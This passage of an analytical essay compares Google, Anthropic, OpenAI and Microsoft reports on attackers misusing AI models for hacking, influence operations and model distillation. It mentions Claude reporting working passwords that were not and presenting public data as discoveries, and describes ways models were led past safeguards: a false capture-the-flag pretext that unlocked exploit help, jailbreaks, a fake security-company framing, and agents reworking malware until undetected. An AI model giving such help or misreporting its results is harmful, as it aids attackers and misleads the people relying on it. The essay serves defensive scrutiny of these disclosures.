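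As for weaker attackers, GTIG cited the frameworks' "low barrier to entry" and thought it highly likely that their use would continue. This is plausible because several of the frameworks are open source, so anyone can download them. But there is little direct evidence that AI has helped such attackers. GTIG has not said how skilled the operator of exploit_agent was, though a careful professional would probably not have left the server exposed. HONESTCUE, the malware prototype from the previous year, probably came from someone with limited skills, but GTIG did not report any victims.

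### Influence operations

Propagandists seem to have gained less. In May 2026, GTIG reported that information operations (IO) actors were still using AI for research, writing, translation and help with coding. It had not found the resulting content in circulation, and it said none of these efforts had "created breakthrough capabilities for IO campaigns". Actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters. GTIG saw the main advances in AI-generated narration and in the tools the actors were building to support their work.

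GTIG did find suspected AI content when it searched the open internet. The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload had apparently cloned the voices of real journalists and put false messages into authentic videos. The campaign had long made fake videos with media organizations' branding, so GTIG treated the cloned voices as an improvement on an established tactic.

The later reports do not appear to contradict this conclusion. ITPro's account of the September report covers only hacking. In November, according to Matthews, Google described state-backed groups and others using AI to create fake identities and political content, much as they had before. Matthews does not indicate that the material reached or persuaded more people.

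One possible reason is that speed helps a propagandist less than a hacker. A hacker who is quick enough gets in before the flaw is patched, but a propagandist who writes a thousand articles in an hour still has to get people to read and believe them.

### The missing comparison

Measuring uplift requires comparing what attackers did with AI to what they would have done without it, and GTIG's investigators can see only the first. They could not establish, for example, how long the criminals behind the six-hour campaign would have needed with ordinary scripts. AI hardly mattered if they would have needed eight hours, but it mattered a great deal if they would have needed two weeks.

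Researchers could supply the missing comparison by giving two groups of similar skill the same practice target, letting only one group use a model, and measuring the difference in results. Nobody can run such a test on real criminals, and adding more cases to GTIG's files would not replace it, because the files would still not show how many of the AI-assisted attacks would have happened anyway.

Counting exploits that show signs of AI can overstate how much AI adds to attackers' abilities, because the attackers may not have needed it. Google's reports could also understate it, because Google may never notice attackers who use AI quietly and well.

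Trends over time offer a rough substitute. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Markovic adds that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August. One would expect a rise of that size if AI were helping attackers find flaws. But August could be an unusual month, and defenders, who also use AI, may simply be detecting more attacks. The zero-day count also has little bearing on exploit_agent, which attacks flaws that already have a patch. A better measure for such systems would be the time between a patch and the first working exploit, tracked over several years.

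## What does Google disclose, and how do other companies' reports compare?

Google gives outsiders much more to check about malware than about conversations with Gemini. In November 2025, GTIG linked its table of five malware families to samples on VirusTotal, which Google owns. A security team can look up a sample's fingerprint there and search its own computers for the same file. GTIG also published the two requests that PROMPTSTEAL sends to its model. In February 2026, GTIG shared its indicators of compromise in a collection that is free to registered users.

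Readers mostly can't check GTIG's account of the conversations with Gemini. GTIG occasionally prints a prompt, but it usually paraphrases Gemini's answer or leaves it out. It names many of the groups and describes what they wanted, sometimes in detail. APT42, for example, used Gemini to develop and test a "Data Processing Agent" that would turn plain-language questions into searches of personal data. The group wanted to link phone numbers to their owners, track people's travel and list people with something in common. GTIG says it disabled the accounts, but not whether the tool worked or whether APT42 kept a copy.

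Some omissions have an obvious security reason. GTIG did not name the administration tool that criminals planned to attack with their zero-day in May 2026, and naming it could have pointed other attackers to the flaw. But GTIG also didn't say whether a fix was available, which administrators would need to know. A security reason for withholding the total number of prompts or banned accounts is harder to see, since those totals would be of little use to a hacker.

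### Endings and safeguards

GTIG's descriptions of misuse usually end by saying that Google disabled the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini's safeguards. Eight descriptions in its February 2026 report end with the same sentence about disabling assets. Elsewhere in that report, GTIG says the attackers' "operational security failures" helped Google disrupt their campaigns, but none of the four cases just before that passage describes such a failure. The wording comes from the November report, where it referred to an Iranian group that had exposed its own server.

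In these endings, GTIG doesn't say how long the accounts were active or whether the groups came back. It also gives no refusal rates from before and after it strengthened the model. The endings had barely changed by September 2026, though SecurityBrief reports that Google had disrupted "several" of the campaigns, which may not mean all of them.

A ban may do little to hinder a well-prepared group. In May 2026, GTIG described a Chinese-linked group, UNC6201, that tried to use a script to register premium accounts automatically and get past bot checks. Another, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one account would not necessarily interrupt its work.

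GTIG has become more open about failures of Gemini's safeguards. In January 2025, it said attempts to get around them had been unsuccessful. Hackers had pasted in publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. One group got simple code for converting data between formats, but Gemini refused to write the same code in another programming language. It also refused to write a program for flooding a website with traffic, and the group gave up.

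That was a narrow test, because the hackers could get most of what they wanted with ordinary requests.

In November 2025, GTIG reported that a China-linked group had asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini declined. The group then falsely claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practice hacking, and Gemini gave it information that could help exploit the system. The group later used the same excuse for work on phishing, exploits and webshells. GTIG does not say whether the help led to any further break-ins.

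GTIG begins its note on countermeasures by saying that Gemini's guardrails "provided safety responses during this activity". This is true of the first request, but the second one succeeded, so it is an odd summary of the case. GTIG is more candid about the underlying difficulty that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. If Gemini refused them all, it would also turn away students.

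Google also admitted in its February 2026 report that criminals had used Gemini and other chatbots to write realistic instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a malicious command included as the solution. The criminals then used the chatbots' sharing feature to publish the conversations at web addresses that people trust. GTIG said that they had bypassed safety guardrails, and that the other services they used included ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok.

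### Copying as theft

The February 2026 report first covers attempts by companies and researchers to copy Gemini, then turns to state-backed hackers. The copiers used distillation, training one model on another's answers. One campaign used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarizes before users see it. The prompts covered many tasks, and GTIG inferred that they were meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

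GTIG says Google's systems recognized the attack in real time and "lowered the risk" from it, which is a weaker claim than saying they stopped it. GTIG does not say how many of the prompts got useful answers.

GTIG calls such copying intellectual property theft, and Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls it "a type of corporate espionage". But the copiers had legitimate access to the model, and distillation is a common technique that Google Cloud offers to customers. Google objects that they did it without permission, which breaks its terms of service. GTIG acknowledges that the practice does not usually endanger ordinary users and mainly threatens companies that build or provide models, which include Google.

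Copying a model could also be a security risk, because the copy might not have the original's safeguards. Still, GTIG put these cases first, which gave a threat to Google's business more prominence than phishing aimed at Ukraine. It also did not name any of the companies, although it named state-backed groups throughout.

Like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat copying a model through unauthorized distillation as misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated interactions with OpenAI's models to extract hidden reasoning.

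### What Google sells

Google sells threat intelligence, and some of its reports include a link to request a demonstration of that service. In January 2026, two GTIG employees promoted a related product in *Operationalizing Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Brubaker and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026). Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), with GTIG as the listed author, announced the November findings and promoted Google AI Threat Defense.

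This gives Google a reason to make attackers look formidable and Gemini look safe. The claims that deserve the most caution are therefore those that serve either purpose and that nobody outside Google can check, such as the statement that Google strengthened the model after each case. Google has not always exaggerated the threat. In January 2025, GTIG played it down, although a more alarming report might have helped Google sell defenses. Other companies can also examine the malware samples, and Google would lose customers if its threat intelligence proved unreliable.

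Other AI companies have interests too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that criticized American data centers and technology policy. OpenAI linked one group of the accounts to false claims that hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data. It called data centers part of the foundation of "democratic AI", but also reported that most of the posts got little or no engagement.

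### Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first such findings in February 2024, almost a year before Google. They named five state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The Russian group, Forest Blizzard (Microsoft's name for APT28), had asked about satellite communications and radar. This supports one of GTIG's later guesses, that it saw so few Russians on Gemini because they preferred another Western model.

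OpenAI concluded that its models gave these groups only limited, incremental help, and it reported similar findings in October 2025 in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It said it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. It reported that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, but it saw them gain no novel offensive capability from its models.

### Anthropic's espionage case

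By then Anthropic had begun to describe attacks in which AI did much more of the work. In August 2025, it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. On November 13, 2025, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them.

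The operators built a system that gave Claude small technical tasks and told it that it was working for a legitimate security company. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a discovery.

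The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it counted the work. Humans chose the targets and approved important steps, and one such decision may matter more than hundreds of automated scans. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Without these indicators, other organizations could not search their systems for the same attackers, and security companies had little they could use to check Anthropic's account.

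Google's report, published eight days earlier, gave a very different impression. GTIG also described a suspected Chinese group that used AI at many stages of an intrusion, from studying targets to stealing data, but classed this as a productivity gain. The products probably explain part of the difference. The group in Google's report asked Gemini questions and had to act on the answers itself, whereas Claude Code can run commands. Anthropic could therefore see parts of the attack as they happened, while Google often saw only the preparation. However, Google published malware samples that anyone could search for, and Anthropic published none.

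### Later reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. It has a section on indicators of compromise, which at least partly addresses the earlier complaint. It also states plainly how much Claude did for attackers. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. GTIG described no such check in PROMPTFLUX.

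Anthropic tries to measure uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between individual attackers and well-funded state groups. One criminal affiliate, for example, took over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 organizations' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. But Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so its conclusion may be right about those cases but not about most misuse of Claude. Google's January 2025 report was closer to a survey, since it covered the Gemini use of every state-backed group that GTIG had identified.

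OpenAI's 2026 reports give more attention to influence operations than Google's do. OpenAI also rates how far each campaign spread beyond its own accounts, which Google's reports mostly don't do. It put the accounts in its June report in Category One, the lowest. It also described how its models responded to particular requests. They refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, and OpenAI says they answered a question about a surveillance system with general advice on storing data, but not on how to collect it.

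OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. OpenAI put the Russian one in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. They also ran a fake research center in Latin America, and much of its published work seemed to be original writing by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). An operation that uses AI can therefore have a large impact even if AI contributes little to it.

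| | Google, 2025–2026 | Anthropic, August 2025 to September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 to October 2026 | Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse of Gemini; later also malware, forums and other companies' models | Misuse of Claude; one campaign in November 2025, seven areas in September 2026 | Hacking, scams and influence; only influence in October 2026 | State-backed hackers using OpenAI's models |
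| Unit of reporting | Hacking group or malware family | Operation, often with Anthropic's own label for the attacker | Network or cluster of accounts | Hacking group |
| Numbers | Group counts and shares of use; over 100,000 prompts in one case | Victims and stolen records; 80–90% of tactical work by AI in November 2025 | Over 40 networks by October 2025; impact ratings in 2026 | Five groups |
| Technical indicators | Malware samples; a free collection in February 2026 | None in November 2025; a section on them in September 2026 | Screenshots of posts in June 2026, but no list of indicators | A list of techniques |
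| Failed safeguards | Attempts "unsuccessful" in January 2025; a false pretext worked in November 2025 | Describes Claude carrying out large parts of attacks | Describes refusals and a partial answer in June 2026 | Describes a refusal |
| Verdict on uplift | Productivity gains at first; autonomous attacks by November 2026 | Large gains, especially for individuals and small groups | Faster work but no novel capability, as of October 2025 | Limited and incremental |

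Attackers also move between companies' models, so each company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that more attackers seemed to be using several models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Even if each company reports that its own model contributed little, the combined contribution could be large.

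### Who gains from the detail

Published detail has helped defenders in some cases. ESET's public analysis of PROMPTSPY gave GTIG a starting point for its own, which found further capabilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with hacking groups already described by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such information lets an AI company recognize a hacker whose prompts might look innocent.

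Some of the benefits do not depend on publication, however. GTIG privately warned the maker of the vulnerable administration tool. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that began one investigation, and OpenAI later shared further information with other companies and the authorities. Publication mainly helps the many organizations that are not part of these private exchanges.

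Attackers can also read the reports, and may copy techniques from them or learn which mistakes got other people caught. In September 2026, Anthropic said that a method it had described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, which is consistent with copying. But it also noted that anyone can download agent frameworks with much of the same functionality, so attackers did not need Anthropic's report to learn the method.

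Attackers who use a monitored model can give defenders useful information. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, which was moving from publicly available hacking tools to its own malware, told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project or writing a paper. It then pasted in a script that revealed its control server and encryption key, which helped GTIG disrupt the group's wider campaign.

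By publishing the case, GTIG also showed other hackers that they should remove such secrets before asking for help, or use a model that nobody monitors. TEMP.Zagros itself probably learned little, since it could have guessed what went wrong after Google disrupted its campaign, but other groups may have learned more.

It is hard to tell whether reports like these drive attackers away. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations favors Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own machines. But the Chinese operators in its June 2026 report were still using ChatGPT more than two years after OpenAI began publishing such cases. Attackers who do leave may be reacting to bans, refusals or cost, all of which would exist even if the companies published nothing.

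Whether a disclosure helps defenders more than hackers also depends on which details it includes. GTIG sensibly publishes malware fingerprints but withholds the signals that Google uses to recognize hackers' accounts. Defenders can use a fingerprint to search for a file, and the malware's author learns little from it except that someone has found the file. A description of the signals would be much more useful to hackers.
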